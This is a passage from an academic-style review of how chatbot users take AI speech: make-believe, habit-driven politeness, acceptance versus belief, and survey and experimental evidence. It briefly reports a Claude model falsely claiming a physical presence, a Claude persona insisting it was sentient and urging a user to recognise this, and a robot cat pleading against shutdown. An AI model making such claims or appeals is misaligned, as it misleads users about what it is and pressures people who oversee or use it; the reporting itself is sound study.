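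This gives fictionalists part of an answer to Löhr, who worried that nobody is responsible for a chatbot's false statements. Although the speaker is imaginary, a real organisation can be responsible for what it says. This answer works less well for general-purpose chatbots, because nobody has endorsed the particular statement.

Voinea, Register and colleagues, in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, ask who is responsible when conversations with a chatbot lead someone to harm themselves or others. They treat chatbots as fictional characters and compare them with novels and video games. One difference they examine is how much control the creators have over the content, since a novelist chooses every sentence but a chatbot's developers do not see most of what it writes beforehand.

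### Chatbots as interactive characters

Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, develops fictionalism for talking software in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026). In the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he first challenges the view that chatbots really have minds, arguing that many mental states, including emotions and perceptions, seem to depend on having a living body, so it is unclear how a digital system could have them. He then proposes that users often imagine they are talking with a thinking partner, as they imagine characters in more traditional fiction.

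These fictions differ from novels. The user helps create the story and appears in it, and it has no author in the usual sense. The story also mixes real and imaginary things. According to the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, Roberts thinks this explains why people confide in chatbots but have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, and don't worry that it gets lonely between conversations.

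That is probably true of most people who close a chat window, but when the company behind Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic features in 2023, some users posted on Reddit that they were crying and grieving. Fictionalists can point out that viewers also grieve when a favourite television character dies. But some of the Replika users described losing a partner, and grief alone does not show whether they were still pretending.

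The mixture of real and imaginary things matters most for trust. Unlike Sherlock Holmes, a chatbot can comment on this morning's opinion polls, in the same friendly voice it uses for everything else. Roberts warns that an unreliable character may seem likeable and convincing enough to persuade users of falsehoods. Such users would be skipping the equivalent of the fifth step in the film example. They would believe the claim outside the game because they like the character, without any reason to think the software gets such things right.

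Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, ask whether fictionalism should make people less worried about chatbots that detect and imitate emotion. Critics fear that users will become dependent on these chatbots, lose autonomy, suffer delusions or be open to exploitation. Some fictionalists are fairly relaxed about these risks because users who are only pretending have not been fooled. Friend and Goffin argue that the theory offers insights but leaves the ethical concerns unresolved.

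Pretence gives users only limited protection, as Clark and Fischer's discussion of emotion helps to show. They cite research in which students watching a clip from the film *Steel Magnolias* felt real sadness and cried, although the story was invented. Likewise, someone who only pretends that an AI companion cares about them can come to need its company, and a business can charge for that company or take it away.

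### Whether the model itself plays a role

Another proposal uses the language of theatre but is mainly about the software. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people think of a chatbot as playing a role. Shevlin (2026) explains in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that this lets people use everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" to predict what a chatbot will do, without supposing that it has a human mind. Shanahan and colleagues offer this as a useful way of thinking and avoid strong claims about whether anything mental underlies the role.

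Evidence that role play describes a model well is not evidence about whether its users are pretending. A user who sincerely believes that a companion app loves them is not pretending, even if the software is best described as playing a loving partner. Friends who put questions to a Ouija board are pretending, although the board plays no role.

Role play is a helpful description of some strange chatbot behaviour. In a test by the AI company Anthropic, a version of its model Claude ran a small vending business in the company's offices. It claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". Claude had produced what a human shopkeeper might say, and it need not have believed it had a body to do so.

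Shevlin objects that role play normally needs someone to play the role. An angry character in an improvised scene sounds angry because a real actor intends it. He asks why predictions based on a chatbot character's beliefs and goals turn out to be correct if there is nothing mental behind the character. One possible answer is that the model combines patterns from human writing. Shevlin compares this with a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result makes sense although no single person planned it. He thinks this explanation suits older models, which drifted between voices, but suits current assistants less well, because they keep a stable character, take in new information and work with other systems. He therefore takes seriously the idea that such models have something like beliefs and desires.

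This objection is much weaker against Mallory or against Clark and Fischer. Clark and Fischer distinguish depictions that rely on actors from those that rely on props, and they class social robots with the props. A prop can represent something without performing or understanding what it represents, as when a doll represents a baby or a banana represents Brutus's dagger. Users could pretend that a chatbot is a knowledgeable friend whether or not it has beliefs. If it does have some, what they pretend would happen to be partly true.

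### Do people treat robots as real agents?

Eng, Yam and Gray (2023) think, in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, that the idea of depiction fails once people are face to face with a robot. They compare robots with the actors in a haunted house. Visitors would laugh if someone asked them whether the werewolves were real, but they scream when one chases them down a dark corridor.

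Eng and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers told participants to switch off a robotic cat and said this would wipe its memories and personality. The cat pleaded with them: "You are not really going to switch me off, are you?" Some participants answered it, saying things like "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!" Eng and colleagues argue that people who took the cat for a mere depiction would have switched it off without any trouble.

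Clark and Fischer reply that depictions are supposed to absorb people. Calling *King Lear* a mere depiction ignores the story, which is what audiences care about. People at *Hamlet* feel real shock when Hamlet stabs Polonius, but they don't call for help. Clark admits that he sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. On this account, someone who apologises to a robotic cat is absorbed in the depiction in the same way.

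They also make a weaker argument, that if people see robots "as" real agents, then the robots are not real agents, so their critics have agreed that robots are depictions. But Eng and colleagues are describing how people take robots, and people can mistake something for real, which is different from make-believe.

The main reply shows that screams and apologies fit the depiction view, but for the same reason they cannot confirm it. Better evidence would come from what people do when they have something to lose by keeping up the pretence. Few theatregoers would risk their jobs for a character in a play. Lemoine went public about LaMDA, sought legal representation for it and lost his job at Google, and Shevlin reasonably takes this as a sign that he meant what he said.

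An experiment on conformity is harder to explain as absorption in a story. Eng and colleagues cite a study in which a robot misjudged the length of a line and people gave in to pressure to agree with it. People watching a play do not usually misreport a line's length because a character gets it wrong. The participants might have thought that the robot had good sensors, or gone along with it as part of the game. The result is still a reason not to assume that people who are pretending about a speaker will keep their own judgement about facts.

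### Can people report that they are pretending?

Researchers can ask users whether they are pretending, but Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, gives several reasons to be careful with the answers. A survey question may be the first time someone has thought about how they regard a robot. They then have to remember an encounter in which they were busy keeping up with the robot. They may also be unsure whether the question is about the machine or the character, and some may keep up the pretence while answering. In one study, children aged 9 to 15 struggled to say what kind of thing a robot called Robovie was.

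Clark and Fischer respond that depictions, which children begin to use at about 18 months, are a basic part of human communication, and that people absorbed in a novel don't have to renew their pretence with every sentence. This answers the suspicion that make-believe takes too much mental effort, but not Rueben's main worry, since people can easily do many things they cannot describe.

The same problem affects evidence against fictionalism. Clark and Fischer discuss a study that asked people whether gadgets had "a mind of their own", including a pillow that its owner could program to give a hug. They think that participants answered metaphorically, and would have said no if asked whether the pillow really or literally had a mind. This is plausible for a pillow, but chatbots talk at length about their own thoughts and feelings, so researchers need to ask the literal question about them separately.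 Even then, people's behavior, such as Beth's sudden switch to Danish, is a useful check on what they report.

### Can the pretence last?

Shevlin's other objection is that playful talk about a chatbot's mind, which he calls "ironic", is hard to keep up. Readers of a novel easily remember that the characters are invented. Systems such as Replika speak in the first person, use emotional language and try to build a relationship with the user, often because their designers explicitly want to weaken that awareness. To see such a system as only playing a role, a user would have to keep suppressing the social reactions it was designed to produce. Shevlin concludes that the role-play view may be unworkable as advice for the general public, even if it is coherent.

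A fictionalist can reply that film-makers and puppeteers also work hard to absorb their audiences. Audiences hear a ventriloquist's voice coming from the dummy's mouth and enjoy the illusion without believing that the dummy is speaking. Clark and Fischer say that people can stay immersed until something goes wrong, such as an actor forgetting a line, which reminds them of the machinery behind the performance.

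But a chatbot may lack the cues that show theatregoers they are watching a performance. In Clark and Fischer's own theory, a depiction needs a framework that shows people how to take it, like the sign beside *David*. A playgoer has a ticket, a stage and a curtain. The television producer Rob Burley had none of these when he formed an intense friendship with "Tom", a version of Claude that claimed to be sentient and asked Burley to recognise its consciousness. When a character denies that it is a character, the user needs some other reason to go on treating it as one. The pretence may therefore be more stable with some products than with others, depending partly on whether their makers present them as characters, tools or friends.

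A user who goes from pretending that Siri speaks to believing that it does may still believe the same answers to factual questions. They will still expect the film at 8pm, for example, but may now take Siri's word for it instead of relying on the software's record.

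## The view that users' attitudes are mixed or unsettled

Many people thank chatbots. If a friend asked why, some would call it a joke, a few would say the chatbot deserved it, and others would have no ready answer. According to the mixed view, users often have no attitude more definite than these answers suggest, because many neither believe that someone is answering them nor consistently pretend that someone is.

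In different versions of this view, someone might be polite to a chatbot out of habit, decide to go along with what it says without believing it, or be in a state partway between belief and imagination.

### Politeness to machines

In 1994 the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his team tested whether people are polite to computers, in an experiment described in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023). Students took a lesson on American culture at a desktop computer. It showed them 20 facts, asked 12 questions, gave everyone a score of eight, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and ten on an identical one in another room.

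People tend to give a teacher kinder feedback when the teacher asks for it than when someone else does. The students did the same with the computer, rating it 5.6 out of 10 when they answered on that computer and 4.5 when they answered on another. They used computers every day and many could program, so they probably didn't think it had feelings to hurt.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attribute such results to habit. They say people have practised politeness and returning favours so often that they do both without thinking about whether the situation calls for it. Similarly, a driver used to manual cars may reach for a clutch pedal in an automatic without believing or pretending that the car has one. Nass and Moon argue that neither anthropomorphism nor deliberate social behaviour can explain the findings. For example, people thought a "specialist" television set provided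 better content than a "generalist" one, which is hard to explain by saying they thought of the television as a person.

The idea of mindless behaviour comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) ran three field experiments to test whether people respond to requests without noticing if the words make sense.

The evidence that people are polite to computers is weaker than its fame suggests. Heyselaar repeated the 1994 experiment with 132 people, and both groups gave the computer an average rating of 5.7. In 2020, Leichtmann and Nitsch also failed to find the predicted effects with robots in a study modelled on Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), *Are People Polite to Computers?* Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially to new technology and stop once it becomes familiar. In support, *Generational differences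 in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults under 30 no longer show the effect, while older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51.

If the effect does fade, that counts against another explanation that Nass gave with his colleague Byron Reeves. They thought our brains respond automatically to anything that behaves socially, because our brains evolved when only living things did. A change within 30 years is more likely to come from habit, since brains evolve little in that time.

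The replication may have failed for reasons other than novelty. The original study had only ten students in each group, so its result may have been a fluke. Heyselaar also suggests that her participants may have assumed the two computers were connected, and so been polite on both. Both average ratings were close to the higher of the two original averages, which fits this suggestion.

The desktop computers in these experiments avoided even the word "I", whereas chatbots hold conversations. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots are newer and give stronger social cues. It also describes a revised theory that people follow habits learned from using media as well as habits learned from other people. If so, someone might thank a chatbot simply out of a habit formed by using chatbots.

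### Accepting an answer without believing it

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, from suspicion to certainty. Acceptance is a voluntary policy of treating a claim as true when reasoning and deciding what to do, and a person either adopts it or doesn't. A juror may feel sure that the defendant is guilty but accept, in reaching a verdict, that the prosecution has not proved it.

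Suppose a tourist asks a chatbot whether a museum is open on Mondays, and it says yes. The tourist may have no firm belief either way but still plan Monday around the answer. They have accepted it, and should also accept what they can see follows from it, such as the need to keep Monday afternoon free. If they were travelling across the country just for the museum, they might not accept the same answer until they had checked it. In *Acceptance without Belief*, Mosterín (2002) says the main difference between acceptance and belief is that only acceptance depends on context.

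People can also believe something without accepting it. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, imagines a man who sees a dog in his living room and can't help believing it is there. When his doctor and his best friend tell him that he is hallucinating, he accepts this and goes to hospital. Similarly, a nurse might find a chatbot's answer about a drug convincing but refuse to act on it because the hospital requires another source.

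Acceptance may turn into belief without the user noticing. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes how a user might begin to endorse a theory's conclusions without forming those beliefs independently. Similarly, the tourist might at first only plan as if the museum opens on Mondays, but go home convinced that it does.

Transcripts often don't show whether a user believes what a chatbot said or has only gone along with it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, looked for users who had come to believe something distorted. Under the study's rules, the answer is recorded as "unknown" when a user seems to accept information but may not believe it. A reply such as "That makes sense" does not count as evidence of conviction.

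### Treating one chatbot in two ways

A user can also switch between treating a chatbot as a speaker and as an instrument. Freiman (2023) argues that beliefs people get from conversational AI fit neither category well. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, suggests classifying them by what the user does with the output. A user who takes an answer at face value treats the chatbot like a person giving testimony, while one who interprets the answer first treats the chatbot as an instrument. People interpret clocks this way when they see 1:55:06 and, as they usually do, conclude only that it is about 1:55. A user might do both in one conversation, believing the chatbot about a museum's address but reading "opens at ten" as "probably opens in the morning".

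Iizuka also shows how users could learn from an unreliable chatbot by ignoring answers that seem wrong. Let *a* be the share of its answers that are true. Let *b* be the chance that the user judges an answer correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Then the share of believed answers that are true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If 60% of a chatbot's answers are true and the user judges both true and false answers correctly 90% of the time, then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%, of the answers the user accepts are true. If the user's judgement is no better than a coin toss, the share is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60%, the same as for all the answers.

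Social habits may lower *b*. People learn to spot falsehoods partly from how other people behave, and nobody yet knows whether chatbots give similar signs. Iizuka worries that users who unconsciously perceive a chatbot as a person will look for the wrong signs. A user could therefore become worse at judging answers without believing that the chatbot has a mind.

### Ironic and unironic attribution

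In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin calls a mental state attribution unironic if the person means it literally and would sincerely stand by it on reflection. People usually mean it this way when they say their dog is anxious about a thunderstorm. Ironic attributions, such as those about characters in novels, are not meant literally. Shevlin thinks that many users of companion apps fall in between. They may be at least somewhat playful or open-minded about their AI friends, or unsure whether to take their own words seriously.

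Shevlin argues that belief is graded and has several dimensions, so a language model might have states that resemble human beliefs in some ways and not in others. His argument is mainly about chatbots, but he draws on work about people, which applies at least as well to users.

One of his examples is Capgras delusion, in which a patient insists that an impostor has replaced a close relative. Patients often hold this idea firmly but don't fit it into the rest of what they think. For instance, they may not work out who made the switch and why. The philosopher Andy Egan suggests that such delusions are "halfway" states with some features of belief and some of imagination. An attitude could be closer to belief or to imagination in how it responds to evidence, how far the person draws conclusions from it, and how much emotion it carries.

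This possibility weakens Mallory's argument for make-believe. Mallory reasoned that if Weizenbaum's secretary had really believed that the program DOCTOR was intelligent, she would have believed many other remarkable things too. But Capgras patients show that people can sincerely insist on something without drawing the obvious conclusions. The secretary may have half-believed that something understood her, without being deluded and without ever thinking about what would follow if it did.

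### Datteri's taxonomy

Datteri sorts people's attitudes by their beliefs about whether a machine has mental states. He calls these attitudes "folk-ontological stances", meaning everyday views about what exists. His examples involve a small robot and an apple, but the same distinctions apply to a user who says, "ChatGPT thinks the dose is safe."

| Stance | What the user believes | What the user might mean |
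|---|---|---|
| Realism | The chatbot has mental states | ChatGPT literally thinks that the dose is safe |
| Eliminativism | It has no mental states | Nothing about its mind; this is just a quick way of passing on the answer |
| Reductionism | It is in some non-mental state that makes the sentence reasonable | The model gave "safe" a high probability |
| Fictionalism | It has mental states within a story | In our role play, the ship's doctor thinks so |
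| Agnosticism | Nothing either way | The user has never formed a view about whether ChatGPT thinks |
| Instrumentalism | Any of the above; the user decides to assume mental states | Assuming that it thinks so helps me to predict its next answer |

Instrumentalism differs from the others because it is a decision, a case of acceptance in Cohen's sense. Datteri therefore calls it a stance about knowledge. A user might assume that ChatGPT "wants" to agree with them, and so avoid revealing which answer they prefer. Both agnostics and realists can do this. Other combinations are also possible, since an engineer may be sure that chatbots have no minds and use "thinks" to describe a computation.

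Datteri uses "agnosticism" to mean having no belief about the machine's mind. Someone who says "I'm not sure whether it thinks" may still hold a belief they haven't noticed, so a survey cannot identify agnostics just by counting such answers. The taxonomy also has no obvious place for a user who thinks there is perhaps a one in three chance that their companion app has feelings, because this user has a view but it falls short of realism. Datteri calls the taxonomy provisional and wants researchers to study directly what people believe about robots' minds.

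### Attribution and commitment

Many researchers say that people can attribute mental states to a robot without taking any position on whether those states are real. Datteri finds this hard to make sense of, and asks what makes it true that someone has attributed a belief to a robot. Saying "the robot believes this is an apple" can't be what makes it true, because people sometimes say such things without meaning them, and can think them without saying anything. Behaviour can't be what makes it true either, since a person can attribute a thought to a robot while standing still.

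Datteri concludes that attributing a mental state to a robot means believing that the robot has it. Someone who believes that a robot has a mental state is committed to that state being real. Datteri does not see how a belief could be non-literal, as a sentence can.

The argument depends on this definition, and Datteri accepts that others may prefer a different one. If saying that a system thinks something counts as attributing a thought to it, then people attribute thoughts without commitment all the time. Researchers also want a looser notion for cases like an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, whose participants described moving geometric shapes as if they had desires, though few people would conclude that the participants thought the shapes had minds.

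The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known version of the looser notion. A person who takes this stance treats something as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and predicts its behaviour from that. For example, someone playing a chess computer can assume that it wants to win, and so expect it to capture an undefended queen. Dennett says the player would make the same calculation whether or not they thought the computer really had beliefs.

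Datteri would say that a player with no view about the computer's mind has accepted that it wants to win but has attributed nothing to it. So far, he and Dennett may differ only over the word "attribute". But Dennett also thinks that such predictions succeed because they pick out "real patterns" in behaviour. As *Three frameworks for AI mentality* explains, his view makes it fairly easy for a system to count as having beliefs. On this view, a user who predicts a chatbot well by considering what it believes may be saying something true when they describe its beliefs, even if they regard the description as only a useful trick. The gap between realism and instrumentalism is then much smaller than Datteri's table suggests.

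### What the mixed view predicts

The mixed view allows users to believe, pretend, do both or do neither, but not all data would support it. If half the people in a survey said that chatbots have feelings and half said they don't, each person might still have a settled opinion. The view is about individuals, so researchers need to question or observe the same people more than once to test it.

Researchers could test this by asking people whether a chatbot understands them, and then whether it *literally* understands them. People who hold the literal reading should say yes both times. People who are pretending should switch to no once they realise the question is serious, and should keep saying no. Unsettled users' answers should depend more on which question came first or whether they have just had a warm conversation with the chatbot. A single switch from yes to no would not show that someone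 is unsettled, since people who are pretending should also switch.

Someone in one of Egan's halfway states might keep saying that their companion app literally cares about them, but never wonder whether it suffers when they delete it. Someone who was pretending should drop the claim under serious questioning, and someone with an ordinary belief should take the question of suffering seriously.

Raising the stakes is a less straightforward test. If people check a chatbot's answer before an expensive trip but not before a walk, they may have changed what they accept, but someone who believed the answer was 90% likely to be right would do the same. A more informative test would raise the cost of acting as if the chatbot had a mind, for example by asking people to pay to stop someone wiping its memory. Committed believers should be willing to pay something, and people who are only pretending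 should stop when the money is real. Unsettled users might pay just after the chatbot has pleaded with them and refuse the next day.

Distracting users could help show whether they are polite to machines out of habit or pretence. Reeves and Nass held that consciously treating a machine as human takes effort and tends not to happen when people are tired, whereas automatic social responses take no effort. On that view, distracted users should stay polite if they are acting from habit and become less polite if they are pretending. The test would not rule out Clark and Fischer's account, on which people absorbed in a depiction need little effort to stay absorbed.

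People also give inconsistent answers when they are bored or the questions are vague. Researchers could check for this by asking the same people the same questions about a friend and a toaster. If their answers about chatbots changed no more than their answers about the toaster, the changes would not be evidence that people are especially unsettled about chatbots.

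## Which stance people report and show

The literal, make-believe and mixed views differ over what users believe. If most people take a chatbot's statements as assertions, most should believe there is a speaker making them. If most are pretending, they should deny that there is a speaker once they see that the question is serious. Surveys offer a first check, but nearly all of them cover beliefs about minds or consciousness rather than assertion.

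### Asking people directly

The survey closest to the philosophers' distinctions is about robots. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (2026), Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, including Datteri, turned three of the stances in Datteri's taxonomy into plain statements. The realist statement was that today's robots "have thoughts and intentions", the anti-realist one was that they "lack genuine thoughts and intentions", and the agnostic one began "I don't know whether". The 66 Swedish-speaking participants rated their agreement with each statement, picked the one that fitted their view best and said how confident they were. They then did the same for robots in principle, including future ones.

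| | Anti-realist | Agnostic | Realist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's robots | 71.2% (47 people) | 24.2% (16) | 4.5% (3) |
| Robots in principle | 51.5% (34) | 30.3% (20) | 18.2% (12) |

Anti-realists mostly wrote that robots follow programs and have no biology or consciousness, though several accepted that a robot could simulate thinking. Some agnostics said they knew too little about AI, and others said it was unclear what "thinking" means. The few realists similarly said that robots might count as thinkers under some definitions.

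Next, participants rated 15 claims meant to make them reflect, such as "Bacteria can think" and "Thinking requires a nervous system", and then chose their stance on robots in principle again. Sixty of the 66 made the same choice: 31 of the 34 anti-realists, 19 of the 20 agnostics and 10 of the 12 realists. Thellman and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that the answers express beliefs rather than acceptances in Cohen's sense, because people revise acceptances more readily.

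The answers to the repeated question give little support to the idea that people constantly switch, and more to the idea that a sizeable minority have no view and know it. But repeating the question was a weak test of the mixed view, because a few minutes of general questions gave participants little reason to change their minds, and they could remember what they had just answered. Nobody asked them a second time about today's robots, or after a long, friendly conversation with one.

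The study was a pilot with a convenience sample whose median age was 27. Even in a random sample of this size, three realists would be compatible with a true share of about 1% to 13%. The bigger problem is that the study asked about robots, not chatbots. Participants may have pictured a factory arm or a vacuum cleaner, neither of which talks about having an inner life. In Brian Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT above robots, animals and infants on thinking, so the Swedish figures may be too low for chatbots.

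The anti-realist answer also covers two different stances. Someone who happily pretends that a robot is thinking and someone who regards it as a machine that gives readings should both say that it lacks genuine thoughts. The 71.2% figure therefore fits fictionalism and the instrument view equally well.

### How the wording changes the result

Surveys about chatbots seem at first to show far more belief. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming gave 300 US residents a description of consciousness and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, roughly two-thirds gave an answer above zero. The University of Waterloo's press release *Is AI conscious?* (2024) stated in its headline that most people say yes.

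Most people had not said that ChatGPT has experiences. The two-thirds includes anyone who thinks there is a 3% chance that it does, as well as anyone who is certain. It would presumably include many of the Swedish agnostics, and it would also include any anti-realist who was only fairly sure of their view.

It is also unclear what an intermediate answer means. The phrase in the press release, "some degree of consciousness", does not mean the same thing as some chance of consciousness. A participant who answers 30% may think that the chatbot is probably not conscious, or that it is dimly conscious. Thellman and colleagues think yes/no questions have one advantage here, because they don't treat having a mind as a matter of degree. But they object that such questions give agnostics no answer to choose.

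Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to it. This may be because frequent use makes the idea more convincing or because people who find the idea convincing enjoy using chatbots more, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

A third kind of question asks whether people have ever had a certain experience with AI. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, surveys people in more than 70 countries about AI. According to its *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious*, 36.3% of respondents said they had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". A person could agree because a chatbot once replied well when they were upset, without ever thinking it was conscious. A chatbot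 could also seem conscious to someone who believes it is not.

Other accounts give stronger versions of what seems to be the same result. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that one in three people "believe that their AI might be conscious". Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that a third "have considered" the possibility. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* reports that roughly a third had at some point "believed" their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. Only the last version would be good evidence for a literal reading, and it is the furthest from the wording that CIP first published.

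Four imaginary users show how far the format alone can move the total.

| User | "Is it conscious?" | Chance that it is | "Has it ever seemed conscious?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that it isn't | No | 0% | No |
| Thinks it very unlikely | No | 5% | No |
| Thinks it very unlikely, but one conversation was uncanny | No | 5% | Yes |
| Thinks it probably is | Yes | 70% | Yes |

One in four people says yes to the first question, three in four give a chance above zero, and half say that a chatbot has seemed conscious to them. A journalist could report these as three conflicting findings, even though the same people gave all three answers and none of them changed their mind.

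But the real surveys differ in more than format. Thellman and colleagues asked about thoughts and intentions in robots, Colombatto and Fleming about experience in ChatGPT, and CIP about feelings people had had with any AI. To find out how much of the gap comes from wording, researchers would have to randomly assign people different questions about the same chatbot.

People's views of chatbots depend heavily on which mental state they are asked about. Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, asked 470 Americans without AI expertise to rate language models' capacities from 1 to 7. Abilities such as remembering and knowing things averaged 4.68. Capacities in a group that included pride and telling right from wrong averaged 2.63, and those in a group that included hunger, fear and being conscious averaged only 1.66. So many more people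 should say yes when asked whether a chatbot "knows" things than when asked whether it is conscious. Participants in Stone's study made a similar distinction, rating ChatGPT below everything except robots on experience.

The way language models are presented sometimes changes these ratings. Participants who watched a video of under five minutes presenting language models as companions gave an average rating of 3.37 across all the capacities, compared with 2.89 for those who saw no video. Videos presenting them as machines or tools made no clear difference. Stone varied whether a news story described language models in human or computational terms and found no effect on ratings.

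CIP's regional comparisons show how much agreement with a sceptical statement can depend on its wording. Between 93% and 100% of respondents in Arabic-speaking regions agreed that they "will always perceive AI as a well-oiled machine" and do not believe in its consciousness, compared with only 19% to 22% in Southern Europe. But a Southern European who thinks today's chatbots are plainly machines could reject the word "always" because they are unsure about future ones. The regional groups may also be small, since CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* lists about 1,000 participants in each of several survey rounds. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but it may not reflect different beliefs about the chatbots people use now.

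### Whether people say that machines lie

Questions about whether a machine lied come closer to showing whether people treat it as making assertions. On a common view, lying requires asserting something, so people who sincerely think a machine lied have treated it as something that can assert.

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 Americans a short story about a hotel receptionist called Ken. For some participants Ken was an experienced employee, and for others an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, but says, "The manager is currently not in the hotel." In one version she is in her office, and in another she has just gone out, so Ken's statement is true by accident.

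When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was the employee or the robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the employee had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also blamed the two equally, but they were less willing to say that the robot had intended to deceive the guest when its statement turned out to be true.

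Kneer concludes that the ordinary concept of lying applies to robots just as it does to people. But participants read a story in which the robot "thinks" and "knows", so they did not have to decide whether a robot can think. Similarly, readers of *Little Red Riding Hood* can say that the wolf lied about being her grandmother without having formed a view about the minds of real wolves. The result shows that people readily apply the rules about lying to a machine described as having beliefs, but it is much weaker evidence that they think any actual machine has beliefs.

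Stuart and Kneer (2021) tried to deal with this worry in an earlier experiment, reported in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. They told 513 participants about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Participants later rated four descriptions on one screen: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" (in scare quotes), Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware that the groundwater would be polluted.

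Stuart and Kneer reasoned that people who spoke of the robot's knowledge only metaphorically or fictionally would prefer the scare quotes, or the cautious "had information", for the robot but not for the employee. Participants showed no such difference, and the pattern across the four descriptions was much the same for all three kinds of agent.

This is reasonable evidence against one kind of loose talk, in which "knew" is shorthand for something less, but weak evidence against make-believe. Someone describing a Sherlock Holmes story would say that Holmes knows who the murderer is, without putting "knows" in quotation marks. A participant who imagines the robot as the story describes it should likewise pick the plain word. Participants also rated each of the four descriptions separately, and they could agree with all of them, since anyone who knows a thing has information about it.

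When the pollution made local people ill, participants credited the robot with less knowledge than the employee, although both stories contained the sentence "Jarvis knows this." This suggests that participants were not just repeating the story. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after a real harm people look for a human to hold responsible. If so, what people say a machine knew depends partly on the consequences of saying it, as one would expect of acceptance. The effect was small and did not show up in the overall analysis of the knowledge ratings, so it is only weak evidence.

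Other findings that Kneer mentions also make it unlikely that people credit machines with minds across the board. In a study of machine-made art, people who accepted an AI's painting as art still denied that the AI wanted to make a painting or believed it was making one. Jaime Banks found that people explained robots' behaviour in tests involving white lies and false beliefs much as they would a human's, yet denied that robots have minds when asked directly. We would expect this contrast if people were pretending, or if they were following a habit. Defenders of the literal reading have to explain why people deny the belief when asked about it.

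### Judging a chatbot's answer

Researchers have barely begun comparable experiments with chatbots. The most relevant come from Norms in Language-based Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI), a European project that Kneer leads. The University of Graz describes a preliminary study in which more than 3,000 people imagined asking at an airport counter for the gate of a flight to Paris and being told it was gate 42. In different versions, the speaker who answers guesses wrongly, guesses correctly, knows the gate, or names the flight's usual gate, which may be wrong that day.

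Most participants disliked both guesses, even the one that turned out to be right. They still counted the exchange as successful when a person gave the usual gate and was wrong, because the person had a good reason for the answer. They accepted a chatbot's answer only if it was fully correct.

Of the standards philosophers propose for assertion, people seem to require justification from a human and truth from a chatbot. The instrument view explains this, because nobody excuses a thermometer's wrong reading for being sensible. But a person who takes the chatbot's answer literally might judge it the same way, because they may assume it can check live flight data and so regard "it usually leaves from 42" as a poor reason. A fairer comparison would give the human and the chatbot the same departures screen.

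The NIHAI project's page at HERA, a network of European humanities funders, lists studies comparing assertion norms for chatbots and humans as in preparation. A paper on fictionalism and simulated assertion is under review.

*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan et al., 2025) found that users became more cautious after encountering deceptive information from ChatGPT, and trusted the technology more when they saw advantages in using it. This also leaves open whether they treat ChatGPT more like a person or a tool, since people would become more cautious with either a friend who had misled them or a faulty satnav.

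The surveys and experiments together are strong evidence against the idea that everyone takes the same stance, and they don't support the claim that most people firmly believe AI is conscious. They can't distinguish users who are pretending from users who treat the chatbot as an instrument and read its output that way, because both groups deny that the machine has a mind. They can distinguish people who have no view from people who have carefully settled on a low probability only if the questionnaire offers both answers.

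None of these studies directly measures how people take a chatbot's factual answers, and beliefs about whether a chatbot has a mind are indirect evidence at best. A user who believes their companion app has feelings may still treat the museum opening hours it gives as text copied from a website, while someone who is sure a shop's chatbot has no mind may still take "we're open until six" as the shop's word. CIP found that 27.6% of people would rely on effective emotional support from an AI even if they knew it wasn't "genuine", which suggests that users often treat whether an AI has a mind and how to take what it says as separate questions.

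A direct study would ask people about an answer they had requested. Just after a chatbot gave participants a museum's opening time, researchers could ask whether the chatbot, its maker, the museum or nobody had told them this. They could then reveal that the answer was wrong and see what participants wanted. Someone who had taken the answer as an assertion might want an explanation or an apology from whoever made it, while someone who had taken it as an instrument reading should mainly want to know how often such errors occur.

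## Whether stance changes how far people follow AI advice

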